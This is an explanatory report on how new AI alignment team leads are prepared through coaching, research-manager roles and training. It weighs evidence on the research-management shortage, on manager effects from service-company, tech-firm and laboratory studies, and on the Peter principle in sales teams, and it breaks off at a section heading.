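# Management Training, Coaching and Research-Manager Roles for New Alignment Team Leads

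## The job of a new alignment team lead and the help on offer

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to notice when they don't. Many alignment researchers work in teams at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. A *team lead* is a researcher who chooses a team's research questions and is responsible for its people and results.

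New leads are often former *individual contributors*, employees who do technical work and manage nobody. Years of running experiments teach them very little about hiring, or about telling a colleague that their work isn't good enough. They can get help from a coach, from a few months as a research manager in a fellowship (a training programme for new researchers), or from manager training inside an organisation. All of these take time away from research, so it matters whether they make someone an effective lead sooner than the job alone would.

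Some team leads start with no preparation. Neel Nanda runs the team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he joined as an individual researcher and that the team's lead stepped down a few months later. He had no management experience when he took over, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview.

### What changes for the researcher

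Ben Kuhn tried to become a manager three times before the change lasted. He later wrote an essay about his mistakes, based on a talk to managers at Anthropic. His experience was in software engineering, and some of it applies better than the rest to leading an alignment team.

He first struggled with the loss of feedback. As an engineer he could design something, build it and watch people use it within a day or two. As a manager he gave advice in a meeting and might hear three weeks later that it had helped, or never hear. He took most of a year to learn to tell whether he was being useful, and he lost motivation in the meantime. Alignment researchers already wait longer than engineers to learn whether an idea was good, so they may feel this loss less.

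Programming also distracted him. With only a few reports he had hours free for it, but his mind drifted to software puzzles when it should have been on his team. In the end he allowed himself only programming work that nobody was waiting for. For a research lead, the equivalent would be to stop running the experiments the team's next paper depends on, which is hard for someone who got the job by running experiments well.

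**Choosing and dropping projects.** A lead needs research taste, the ability to spot promising directions, size a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with senior ones, calls it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. A lead must use it on behalf of other people, and must also drop some work. Kuhn's method was to list all his work, rank it with his own manager, decide how far down the list he could get, and delegate or abandon the rest. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders*, a set of principles by a researcher in London, adds that a lead should be firm about the reason for a task but flexible about the task itself, so that people can change course when an experiment surprises them.

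**One-to-one meetings.** The same principles include a weekly face-to-face meeting with each report. The meeting belongs to the report and starts with the person before the project. It is harder to decide how closely to supervise between meetings. One team in London has to write to its manager every morning and evening and prepare slides for the weekly meeting, and the researchers resent it. Kuhn supervised too little. He had read that micromanagement was bad, so he gave a junior engineer full freedom to write a design document, and got back a muddle several days later. His answer was to match supervision to the person's experience of the particular task, since someone can be expert at one task and inexperienced at another, and to ask people directly how much support they want.

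**Feedback and poor performance.** Kuhn at first ignored weak performance or talked himself into thinking the work was good enough. He got past this with practice and support from his own manager, who coached him through the first couple of hard conversations. He felt relieved after each one. He also kept putting off talks about people's careers because something urgent always came first.

**Hiring, money and compute.** *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Andrew Draganov became a team lead. He was in a research training programme when Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, asked him to help with a grant application to the UK government's AI Security Institute. His role grew until he was research lead of a new alignment team of eight. He paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and graded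 the proposals without seeing the names. He thinks this test and the references would have measured research ability about as well without interviews, which mostly served to check fit. Funding took one application for the team and another, to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, for more compute (the processor time that experiments use). Compute given to one project is unavailable to the others, so allocating it is largely the same decision as choosing projects.

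Anthropic has at times split this job between two people. An older job notice, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, describes leading the research, engineering, projects and people of a larger team as too much for one person to sustain, and pairs a technical lead with a manager. An organisation that does this has less need to turn a researcher into a manager, but it has to find a manager.

### Mentor, coach, research manager, line manager

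Suppose a researcher called Ruth has just taken over a team of four at a nonprofit. Her *line manager* is the research director, who has formal authority over her work, performance reviews and pay. If she wants to hire a fifth person or get more compute, she asks the director. Ruth is also the line manager of her four reports, which is the new part of the job for her.

Every other week Ruth talks to a *coach*, someone outside the reporting line who helps a person reach their own goals through regular conversations. The coach can't raise her salary or fix her budget, and may know little about alignment. But she can tell the coach that she dreads talking to the direct report whose work has slipped, which she might not want the director to hear.

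Ruth also takes on two *fellows*, participants in a research training programme (MATS has also called them scholars). She is their *mentor*, the senior researcher who supervises the content of each fellow's project. The programme also employs a *research manager*, who supports the fellows' projects, planning and careers. At MATS, the mentor and fellow by default meet for 30 minutes a week to discuss only research, and the research manager handles everything else, according to *Advice for budding research managers*, written by a research manager. Ruth therefore has help with the human side of managing her fellows, but she handles that side alone for her four reports. The main reason to think that a spell as a research manager could prepare a researcher to lead is that it gives practice in this half of the job, which research does not.

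In practice, the titles are used inconsistently. The same MATS research manager prefers to call the role "research coach", but the programme employs its research managers and uses them to keep track of how fellows are doing, so they are not coaches in the sense above. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, a notice inviting expressions of interest, describes a line manager who handles careers, performance and hiring alongside a research lead who is an individual contributor. It asks for at least two to five years as a manager and offers $340,000 to $425,000. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) asks for two to five years of experience in a mix that can include project management, mentoring or research, and offers $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley. The two jobs differ enough that evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

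### The claimed shortage

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called research management "a substantial bottleneck". The view came from Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, and 80,000 Hours added that it matched what other leaders were saying. Kidd's plausible explanation is that the role takes some knowledge of the research, good interpersonal skills and management experience, and that people with all three who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. He also thinks research managers don't need to be great researchers. MATS hires research managers, so Kidd knows first-hand how hard they are to find, but he also benefits if more people apply.

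The claim has since spread with little new evidence behind it. The London researcher's principles cite the 80,000 Hours article. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, from May 2026, relies on Kidd alone. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of everything its author could find in late April 2026, repeats that research managers are particularly hard to find, but states that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS outside its section on grantmaking. The four publications may therefore amount to not much more than one independent source.

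MATS has also published a more careful account of a different shortage, based on interviews that John Teichman conducted in late 2025, with guidance from Kidd, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a lack of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. Each senior can take on only a few people before quality drops, so organisations hire only those who need almost no supervision and pass over promising juniors. This is a shortage of team leads and mentors, who do have to be good at research, and more research managers would relieve them only in part. Conor Barnes, who runs the 80,000 Hours job board, wrote in a February 2026 reply to *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that organisations may want more staff but lack the management capacity to absorb them.

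Teichman's interviewees also expected AI to raise the level of skill people need. Senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than juniors because they could tell when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and built things that somebody had to rewrite. The interviewees expected demand to fall for junior technical work within two to five years, and to rise for judgment and for people who can direct AI systems. If they are right, supervision, including supervision of AI systems, will become a larger share of the work. MATS describes the study as a synthesis of interview impressions, and its team told a reader that it had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up.

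Other publications from 2026 describe a broader shortage in management and operations. Kairos and Constellation, which run AI safety talent programmes, argued in April that generalists, including people managers and programme managers, are scarcer than researchers. They count more than 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected this year, and about seven fellowships for other roles, with around 300. From their own experience and what organisations in their networks tell them, a research vacancy often draws dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy often draws hundreds of applicants of whom zero to five are qualified. They launched a three-month residency for generalists in the same post. A career review by 80,000 Hours cites two surveys in which senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill.

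Not all sources report the same shortage. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which summarises answers from 38 leaders in the field, lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field as the hardest people to find. It does not list research managers or team leads. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* draws on eight interviews, mostly with field-building and governance organisations. One leader of a small research organisation said the shortage was not among its main problems because a referral had filled its latest gap.

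Job advertisements provide evidence that depends less on anyone's impressions. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of AI safety vacancies on the 80,000 Hours board, and finds that employers hiring for leadership posts mostly want management combined with operations, strategy or policy, with research skills much less important. But advertisements don't show how long a post stays empty, and they would miss a case like Nanda's, where a researcher steps up from inside and no vacancy is advertised. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes this point about leaders generally, arguing that when a researcher fills a leadership gap out of duty, nobody outside can see that the gap existed. It also suggests that great researchers are seldom great leaders, which is close to the Peter principle that organisations promote people for success in their current job until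 they reach one they do badly.

The shortage of senior people who can supervise seems fairly well supported by interviews with people who were trying to hire them. The evidence for a shortage of research managers comes from a few people, most of whom have programme places to fill. Even if both shortages are real, that doesn't show that coaching or training would reduce them.

### How to tell whether help works

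Testing whether help makes new leads effective sooner requires a measure of effectiveness. One option is the time from a lead's appointment to a working team, which an organisation could define as the day when every post is filled and the team has finished a project without the lead's own manager stepping in. Another is staff retention, such as the share of direct reports still on the team after a year. Retention is easy to count but can mislead, since it falls when a lead dismisses a weak performer or when reports leave to run their own teams. The reports' output is closest to what people care about, but it is the noisiest measure, because a good paper may owe more to the researcher who wrote it than to their manager.

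Most evidence about help for leads uses none of these and relies instead on *self-report*, meaning what participants say about their own improvement. Nanda's verdict on his own leadership, "I think it's gone reasonably well", is an honest self-report. But by Kuhn's account, he couldn't tell for most of his first year whether his advice was any use, which is a reason to distrust such verdicts early on.

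A comparison group of people in the same position who did not get the help is better. Without one, improvement from ordinary learning looks like an effect of training. Kuhn felt much better by the end of the year without hiring a coach during his slump. If he had hired one, the coach would have got the credit for his recovery.

Even with a comparison group, a useless course can look excellent if better-prepared leads are more likely to take it. Suppose that 40 out of 100 new leads are well prepared, perhaps because they have run projects before, and need 6 months to get a team working. The other 60 need 12 months. Keen, organised people tend to sign up for courses, so suppose that 30 of the prepared leads and 10 of the others enrol in a course that has no effect. Those who enrol will take 7.5 months on average, and those who don't will take 11.

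| | Prepared (6 months) | Unprepared (12 months) | Average time to a working team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 30 | 10 | 7.5 months |
| Did not | 10 | 50 | 11 months |

The three and a half months that the course seems to save come entirely from who enrolled, which is selection bias. A much larger sample would not remove the bias, because 1,000 leads who chose whether to enroll in the same way would show the same gap.

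A *randomised trial* removes it by assigning people to help or no help by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck. If a coin toss decides for each of the 100 leads, each group will have about 20 prepared and 30 unprepared people and average about 9.6 months, so the useless course will show no benefit. An organisation can do this without forcing anyone to attend. If 40 people apply for 20 places, it can draw lots and compare the winners with the losers, all of whom were keen enough to apply.

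Luck still matters when the groups are small, and there are few alignment teams. If 20 leads are split into two groups of ten with four prepared people in each, swapping one prepared lead for an unprepared lead from the other group moves the averages to 9 and 10.2 months. A trial inside one AI safety organisation would therefore be unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect, which is why the better evidence on managers comes from much bigger employers in other industries.

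## How much a manager changes what a team produces

Help for new leads can be worthwhile only if some leads get much more out of a team than others. Economists use the term *manager effect* for how much a team's output changes when only the manager changes. A team's success doesn't measure this effect, because a mediocre manager may have inherited excellent people. To separate the manager's contribution from the team's, researchers need to observe the same people under different managers, or the same manager with different people.

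### Bosses at a large service company

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) uses records of thousands of workers changing bosses at a very large, unnamed service company. The records cover 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between June 2006 and May 2010. All the workers did the same job with customers, on computers that timed each transaction. Confidentiality kept the researchers from describing the job further, but they compare it to call-centre work or grading scanned exam essays. A typical worker handled 10.3 transactions an hour and belonged to a team of nine. The bosses mostly taught and motivated, and seldom hired people or assigned tasks.

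Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, and the estimate depends entirely on those changes. Suppose Dana handles 10.0 transactions an hour under boss A, then moves to boss B and rises to 10.6. She brought the same ability to both bosses, so it can't explain the rise, but practice or an easier month might. If Eli moves from B to A at the same time and falls from 12.6 to 12.0, practice and season are unlikely explanations, and B looks about 0.6 transactions an hour better than A. The average boss in the data had 49 different workers over the period, so the estimate could average over many such moves.

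They did this with a regression, a formula that splits each worker's output into parts and finds the sizes that fit the records best. For worker $i$ on day $t$, working for boss $j$ in a team of $N$ people, it is

$$q_{it} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_i + X_{it}\beta + \frac{d_0 + d_j}{N^{\theta}} + \varphi_{ij} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $q_{it}$ is transactions per hour. The average worker's ability is $\alpha_0$, and worker $i$'s ability differs from it by $\alpha_i$. $X_{it}$ contains time in the job, the month and the day of the week, and $\beta$ is the weight on each. An average boss contributes $d_0$, and boss $j$'s contribution differs from that by $d_j$. The effect of boss $j$ and worker $i$ suiting each other unusually well or badly is $\varphi_{ij}$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else, such as a run of difficult customers.

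The exponent $\theta$ measures how much a boss's effect on each worker shrinks as the team grows. It runs from 0, where a boss is like a lecturer who can help nine people as much as one, to 1, where a boss is like a private tutor whose time is divided among the workers. The estimated value is 0.3. The boss's total effect on a team of $N$ workers is $d_j N^{1-\theta}$, where $d_j$ is the effect on a team of one, so a boss with nine workers has nearly five times the effect on output that they would have with one.

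Bosses differed a good deal. The standard deviation of the boss effect, a measure of how widely bosses spread around the average, was 4.74 transactions an hour for a whole team. If boss quality follows a bell curve, as the authors assume, a team completes about 6 more transactions an hour under a boss at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten) than under the middle boss, and about 6 fewer under a boss at the 10th percentile. For a team of nine average workers, that works out as follows.

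| Boss | Transactions per hour, each worker | Transactions per hour, whole team |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (10th percentile) | 9.6 | 86 |
| Average | 10.3 | 92 |
| Strong (90th percentile) | 10.9 | 98 |

Replacing the weak boss with the strong one adds about 12 transactions an hour, or 14%. Hiring a tenth average worker would add about 10. In the least favourable version of the regression, the gain from replacing the boss falls to about 9, so the switch adds roughly as much as one extra worker.

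Their claim that differences between bosses dwarf differences between workers is misleading, because it compares a boss's effect on a team of nine (4.74 transactions an hour) with a single worker's effect (1.33). A boss one standard deviation above average adds about 0.5 transactions an hour to each worker's output, which is much less than the difference between an average worker and a good one. The boss matters because all nine workers get that increase. It is fairer to compare the boss with the workers as a group. If the company filled teams of nine at random, chance differences in who was on each team would move team output by about 4 transactions an hour, so the choice of boss matters about as much as the choice of all nine workers.

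The paper's other well-known figure, that the average boss is worth 1.75 average workers, has weaker support. Every team had a boss, so the data can't show how much a boss adds compared with having none. The authors got the figure by assuming that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th.

A more serious worry is that the company may have given its best workers to its best bosses. The study tests this with new hires, whom the company, according to its staff, placed wherever a team had a gap. It rates bosses using only experienced workers, then measures how new hires did under them. For each extra transaction in a boss's rating, new hires under that boss completed 0.7 to 0.8 more transactions. This figure would be 1 if the ratings were perfect and near 0 if they reflected only favourable staffing.

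About a third of a boss's distinctive effect was still there six months later, and about a quarter after a year. Workers may keep more than that, because this measure leaves out anything that all bosses teach equally well. Workers were also 12% less likely to leave in any given period when their boss was one standard deviation better than average.

### People skills in a technology firm

Hoffman and Tadelis (2021), in *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, studied a large high-tech firm, a setting closer to research than service work is. They used surveys to measure how good managers were at managing people, and compared the scores with the firm's personnel records. Employees of the better-rated managers were much less likely to leave. The link held among new workers joining the firm and among workers who switched managers, so it probably doesn't just reflect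 contented teams rating their managers highly.

Most of the other observed outcomes did not consistently improve. People skills may mainly make people want to stay, or the firm's performance records may have been too crude to show other effects, as can happen wherever work is hard to count. The firm seems to have valued these managers, since they got better performance ratings, more promotions and larger raises. But the ratings were subjective, and it is easy to rate a manager highly when few people leave the team.

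For an alignment team, retention alone could justify some effort, since senior researchers are scarce and replacing one may take months. But this evidence is about managers who already had the skills. Later sections cover whether training can teach those skills.

### Managers picked by lottery

Both of these studies depend on firms moving people around for reasons unrelated to how good their managers were. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, avoided that by randomly assigning people to teams in a laboratory experiment at the University of Essex. Of the 555 participants, two thirds were graduate students. One in three participants became a manager, and each manager led four teams, with two new workers each time.

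Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical puzzles. The team's score was its lowest score across the three types, so doing well on the numerical puzzles didn't help if the spatial ones lagged. The manager decided who worked on what, could change this at any time, and solved puzzles too. Managers could see how each person had done on each puzzle type when tested alone. They earned a bonus for their team's results, while the workers got a flat fee, so managers had to motivate them without financial incentives.

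The authors first predicted each team's score from how well its members had done alone:

$$G_g = \gamma_M X_M + \gamma_W X_W + \varepsilon_g$$

$G_g$ is the score of team $g$, $X_M$ and $X_W$ are the solo scores of its manager and workers, and the two $\gamma$ terms are the weights on those scores. The leftover $\varepsilon_g$ is how far the team beat or missed its prediction. Any one leftover could be luck, but if a manager's teams repeatedly beat their predictions with different workers each time, the manager is the likely reason.

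A manager one standard deviation above average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average team to about the 59th percentile. The effect rises to 0.28 when it includes the manager's own puzzle-solving, compared with 0.27 for workers who are one standard deviation more skilled. This fits the result from the service company, where a boss's effect was roughly equal to that of a whole team of workers. The first version of the paper, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), had put the impact of good managers higher, at roughly twice that of good workers.

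Reassuringly, a manager's results with three teams predicted their results with the fourth. The estimate is less stable when it includes only managers chosen by lottery. It is 0.18 in one version and 0.25 in another, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

#### Do the people who want the job do it better?

Before the team rounds, everyone rated how much they wanted to be a manager, from 1 to 10. In 20 of the sessions, the people who gave the highest ratings became managers. In the other 19, managers were chosen by lottery, so some had said they didn't want the role.

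The volunteers' teams did slightly worse, by 0.13 standard deviations, which is about the difference between a team in the middle of the ranking and one at the 45th percentile. If volunteering made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least that big about 9 times in 100. After adjusting for team members' skills and backgrounds, the gap is about 0.10, which is even harder to distinguish from zero. The authors may also be understating the uncertainty. They assigned whole sessions to use either volunteers or a lottery, but calculated their margins of error as if each of the 728 teams had been assigned separately. An unusually lively or tired session would affect all of its teams.

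In the journal version of *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) state without caveats that people who select themselves as managers perform worse than people picked at random. Their results support only the weaker claim that self-selected managers perform no better, and possibly a little worse. This is still useful, because many organisations treat wanting to lead as a qualification.

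The proposed explanation is overconfidence. People who wanted to be in charge overrated their own performance more than those who didn't. Among the volunteers, those who reported the best social skills did worst on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Volunteers who described themselves as outgoing or good at influencing others also tended to be worse managers. This part of the analysis was an exploratory search for patterns after the event, so it needs repeating.

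Two tests predicted who would manage well among people picked by lottery. One measured skill at dividing tasks between people under time pressure, called economic decision-making, and the other was a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Both correlations were modest, just above 0.2. Age, gender and years of work made no visible difference, though most participants had little work experience. In a simulation, choosing managers by the decision-making test beat taking volunteers. It also beat promoting the best puzzle-solvers, a small-scale example of the Peter principle. The gain over volunteers was 0.7 standard deviations of management skill. Since one standard deviation of management skill adds 0.22 to team score, the team's score would rise by about 0.15.

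#### What the better managers did

The researchers traced the manager effect to specific behaviours. In 13% of teams, someone was still working at the end on a type of puzzle that was already so far ahead of the others that more points could not help. Managers one standard deviation above average made this mistake about half as often. Good managers were also more likely to start everyone on the right task, and teams whose managers always did so scored half a standard deviation higher than teams whose managers never did. The same worker also solved puzzles faster for some managers than for others, which the researchers attributed to motivation. Noticing wasted effort and motivating people both mattered more than the initial assignment of tasks.

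#### Checks outside the laboratory

Eight-minute puzzles with strangers are not much like a job, so the researchers also checked the careers of 73 of their managers on LinkedIn. Those who had done one standard deviation better in the laboratory had received 0.16 more promotions a year, on a base of 0.25. This suggests the experiment measured something employers reward, though employers don't promote only good managers.

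They also studied a South American grocery chain that moves managers between stores, using the same logic as the service-company study. A manager one standard deviation better raised a store's sales by an estimated 25%, or $4.1 million a year. That is about five times the equivalent figure for the service company, and there are reasons to doubt it. They identified good managers by their stores' sales, then measured how much sales rose when a good manager arrived. If sales jumped for some other reason just after a manager came, the jump would both make the manager look good and count as the manager's achievement. Also, only about 13% of the 225 managers surveyed worked in more than one store. The decision-making test again predicted which managers did well, while the pattern puzzles did not. This result is more believable because the tests were separate from the sales data.

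#### Leading teams of AI agents

Testing managers on four live teams is expensive and awkward to organise. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025), Weidmann and his co-authors had people lead teams of AI agents and compared their results with how they did leading humans. The two tests agreed closely. The AI version cost $23 a participant, against $114 for the human version, and ran without a researcher in the room. The main difference was that leaders who expressed more positive feeling got better results from human teams but not from AI agents.

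This makes a test like the Essex one affordable for organisations choosing leads, though it would miss some of what makes people good at leading other people. That may matter less if leads spend more of their time directing AI systems, as the people MATS interviewed expect.

### What carries over to alignment research

None of these studies could be repeated on alignment teams, because research produces too few results. The service company recorded about ten transactions an hour for each worker, while an alignment team might finish four papers a year. If papers arrive as independent events, the random variation in a count of $n$ papers is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the total. To be reasonably sure of the 14% gap between the weak and the strong boss above, the random variation should be no more than half the gap, or 7%. That takes about 200 papers, or 50 years of one team's work. Detecting the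 effect of a lead who is one standard deviation better than average, and so raises output by about 5%, would take 400 years.

Even this is generous, since it treats all papers as equal. Transactions are much alike, but one alignment paper may matter more than the other three combined, and people may not agree on which one until years later, when the lead has probably moved on.

So an organisation can't expect results to show whether a particular lead is good, or whether a course improved them, unless the effect is huge. A manager's effect might be larger in research than in the service company. Bosses there had little say over what anybody worked on, while an alignment lead chooses the questions, and a year spent on the wrong one wastes far more than 14% of the team's output. But none of these studies measured the effect of choosing questions. The closest evidence comes from the puzzle experiment,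 where good managers noticed when somebody was working on something that could no longer help. The research equivalent is to stop an experiment whose result won't change the paper, or to drop a project nobody is learning from any more. A lead's own manager can watch for this without waiting for results by asking each month what the team has stopped doing.

The experiment also leaves out the conversations about weak work and careers that Kuhn kept avoiding, because people have no need for them with a stranger they will work with for fifteen minutes. Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't capture conflict resolution or long-term relationships. The evidence from the technology firm is more relevant to those skills, and it suggests that their effects appear in retention. But a team of four may lose only one person every year or two, so retention is a useful measure across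 a whole organisation but a poor one for any single lead.

The result on volunteers probably applies best to alignment teams, because the participants were young, mostly in graduate school and new to managing, as many alignment leads are. It suggests that an organisation looking for a lead should also approach people who haven't asked for the job. Some alignment leads, including Nanda and Draganov, already started that way. But the reluctant managers in the experiment had the job for only a couple of hours, and a researcher who dislikes managing has to do it for years and may neglect it or leave.

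The same result makes the evidence on training harder to interpret. In the previous section's worked example, the better-prepared leads signed up for the course, which made it look more effective than it was. If the leads who volunteer are instead a little overconfident and no more able than the rest, a useful course could look useless. Unless places are assigned by lottery, nobody can tell whether the bias makes a course look better or worse.

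## Promoting the best performer: evidence from sales teams

If some managers get much more out of a team than others, it matters how organisations choose them. The obvious way is to promote whoever does the current job best. *The Peter Principle*, a 1969 book by Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull, satirised this practice, claiming that "every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". A typical example would be a researcher who was promoted for running excellent experiments but can't tell a colleague that her work is poor.

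Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, ran the first large test of the idea. They define it more narrowly than the joke does. A firm follows the Peter principle if, when choosing whom to promote, it gives success in the current job more weight than it would if it only wanted the best managers. A firm could do that by mistake, or knowingly and for good reasons.

### The firms and how the study rated managers

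The data came from a company whose software calculates sales commissions for other firms. They cover 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. Most of the workers sold expensive products or services to other businesses. Sales is a convenient place to test the principle because each worker's output can be measured in dollars, and because selling and managing involve different tasks. Sales workers find clients and close deals. Managers, who had about five subordinates each, assign territories, set quotas, train people and review their performance.

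Benson and colleagues rated managers much as the service-company study did, by following workers who changed managers, and also adjusted for how well each firm was doing in a given month. The ratings are on a logarithmic scale, so workers sell about 6% less under a manager rated −0.06 than under the firm's average manager.

These ratings are noisy because large sales arrive irregularly, and a few of them can greatly change a manager's rating. If the ratings were accurate, a manager at the 75th percentile would get almost five times as much out of the same worker as a manager at the 25th, whereas the strong and weak bosses at the service company were 14% apart. The ratings are therefore of little use for judging one manager, but they can still reveal patterns across a thousand managers.

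### Better sellers made slightly worse managers

In an average month, 0.23% of sales workers were promoted. Doubling a worker's sales relative to colleagues at the same firm raised that chance by 32%, which over a year takes it from about 2.7% to about 3.6%. Having the highest sales in the team added another 0.66 percentage points to the monthly chance, nearly three times the average rate, even after accounting for how much the person had sold.

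But among the people who became managers, each doubling of earlier sales was associated with a 6.1% fall in what each subordinate sold. For a team of five, that is a loss of almost a third of one worker's sales. Doubling sales moves a worker only from the middle of the ranking to the 67th percentile. A worker at the 75th percentile sold 11.5 times as much as one at the 25th in the same firm and month, which is about three and a half doublings.

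The result is less certain than the headline suggests. If earlier sales had no connection with management performance, a link at least this strong would still appear by chance about 5 times in 100. Earlier sales also explain less than 2% of the variation in manager ratings, though some of the rest is noise. The study suggests that sales records are a poor guide to management ability and that, if anything, better sellers tend to be slightly worse managers. It gives no reason to expect that a particular star seller will manage badly.

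Figures from the working paper version of this study still circulate. That version, Benson, Li and Shue (2018), covered 214 firms and reported that doubling sales raised the odds of promotion by 14% and lowered subordinates' sales by 7.5%. The revised version found effects in the same direction, but its promotion figure was more than twice as large.

#### The people who only just got the job

Comparing promoted people can be misleading, because a weak seller who wins a promotion probably had some other quality that impressed the firm, such as skill at calming angry clients. Weak sellers in general may lack such qualities, so promoting more of them could turn out badly.

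The solution was to look at people who only just got promoted. Suppose a firm could score each worker's potential as a manager from 0 to 100. If it cared only about how good its managers were, it would promote everyone above a single cutoff, say 60, and the last star seller and the last mediocre seller promoted would both score about 60. If it lowered the cutoff to 45 for stars, the last star promoted would score about 45, and the firm could improve its managers by promoting one fewer star and one more mediocre seller.

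Nobody can see these scores, but some months have more vacancies than others. Benson and colleagues used the promotion rate in the rest of the firm to identify people who were promoted in a month with many vacancies but would not have been in a month with few. They then estimated how well these borderline managers performed.

| Sales before promotion | What subordinates sold, compared with an average manager |
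|---|---|
| Top third of sellers | 40% less |
| Middle third | 2% less |
| Bottom third | 85% more |

The order fits the Peter principle, and luck alone would produce differences this large less than once in 200 tries, but the sizes are hard to believe. The true figure for the bottom third could be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than three times the average. The method also assumes that people promoted in busy and quiet months got equally good clients, and the study lacked the data to check this.

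"Promotions and the Peter Principle" tests several other explanations. A team might have a lucky year, see its best seller promoted, and then return to normal sales, making the new manager look bad. But the link between strong prior sales and weaker performance as a manager was, if anything, slightly stronger among managers who took over a team they had never belonged to. Star sellers also got larger teams and stronger subordinates, so being given worse teams doesn't explain their results. They were no better at keeping good people or recruiting new ones, and the results held even when managers were given the benefit of the doubt about sales they might have made themselves.

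### Teamwork predicted good managers, and firms ignored it

When several people help to close a sale, the software credits each of them. The average number of colleagues who shared credit on a worker's orders is therefore a rough measure of teamwork. More than 40% of workers had not shared credit on any sale in the past year.

With sales held equal, firms were less likely to promote people who worked with others. Having no collaborators raised a worker's monthly chance of promotion by 0.27 percentage points, more than the average monthly promotion rate. Yet these solo workers made worse managers, with subordinates who sold nearly 30% less, and people with twice as many collaborators had subordinates who sold roughly 30% more. Firms may overlook this because it is hard to tell who did what on a shared sale, so solo work gets more of the credit.

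Benson and colleagues rightly call this part suggestive. Chance alone could produce either link about 7 times in 100, and the evidence is weaker still when they compare only borderline promotions. Even if the links are real, teamwork may not be the cause. People who share sales often handle complicated products and demanding clients, which may be good practice for management. Firms may also put their most conscientious workers on shared accounts. And if a firm started to reward shared credit, workers would soon share credit with colleagues who had done nothing.

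The equivalent in alignment research would be whether other people's projects go better when a researcher is around. Authorship lists record some of this, but they emphasise the first author and are as easy to pad as sales credits. An organisation choosing a lead could learn more by asking a candidate's former collaborators to name the people who helped them when they were stuck.

### Why a firm might accept worse managers

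The paper estimates the sales lost through these promotions by predicting how well each worker would have done as a manager, then comparing the people promoted with the best predicted manager in each team. Subordinates would have sold about 30% more under the best predicted managers. Even a randomly chosen teammate would have done about 12% better than the person promoted.

A firm that changed its promotion policy might not gain the full 30%. The predictions rest on the same weak links with earlier sales and teamwork, plus an assumption about how the errors behave, and they leave out anything the firm would lose by changing. Promotion fills a post, but it also rewards the winner and gives everyone else a reason to work hard. If a weaker seller gets the job over the best one, salespeople have less reason to sell. On this reading, firms put up with some bad managers because the hope of promotion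 motivates the whole sales force, and that motivation would have to be worth the 30% to justify promoting the best sellers.

Some evidence suggests that firms think this way. They gave sales less weight in promotions where managers ran larger teams and a bad choice would do more damage. Doubling the average team size weakened the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. Sales also counted for less at firms that relied more on commission and bonuses, which gave them another way to reward good sellers.

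Passed-over workers reacted as the theory predicts. When a teammate who had sold less was promoted, workers who had outsold that teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later than similar workers who had not outsold them. Their sales also dipped for about three months, but those who stayed seem to have recovered within six months. The main harm to the firm from passing over top performers was therefore their departure.

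This evidence is consistent with firms understanding the effects of their promotion decisions, but doesn't prove that they do. A firm could respond sensibly to team size and still overrate its best sellers. Salespeople already earn large commissions, so they should need the prospect of promotion less than most workers do, but the Peter principle still appeared among them.

The motivation argument seems weaker in alignment if 80,000 Hours is right that most people drawn to AI safety would rather do research than manage it. The hope of promotion would then motivate few of them, and there would be less reason to accept a worse lead for the sake of the incentive. But a team lead also chooses the research questions, which many researchers want very much to do, so promotion may still motivate them. The argument also seems stronger in one way, because senior researchers are scarce, and losing one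 who feels passed over could harm a small organisation more than a mediocre lead would.

### Does a lead need to be an expert?

The study doesn't show that organisations should stop promoting their best researchers. The new managers it tracked had all been salespeople at the firm, so they all knew the work. The study compares excellent sellers with ordinary ones and can't show how somebody who had never sold anything would have managed. A manager may need to know the job, but being even better at it may not help beyond a certain level.

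The required level is probably higher in research. A sales manager can see from the figures that somebody is struggling. In alignment, a junior researcher may bring a striking result that comes from a bug or a missing baseline, and a lead who has never run such an experiment may not think to check. The same lead would struggle to judge whether a project that has produced nothing for three months needs more time or should stop. Benson and colleagues also concede that they couldn't observe everything a strong seller might contribute as a manager, such as choosing new product lines. A team lead's nearest equivalent is choosing research questions, which is central to the job. These differences make the expert's advantage plausible, but they don't show how large it is.

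#### Two employers' answers

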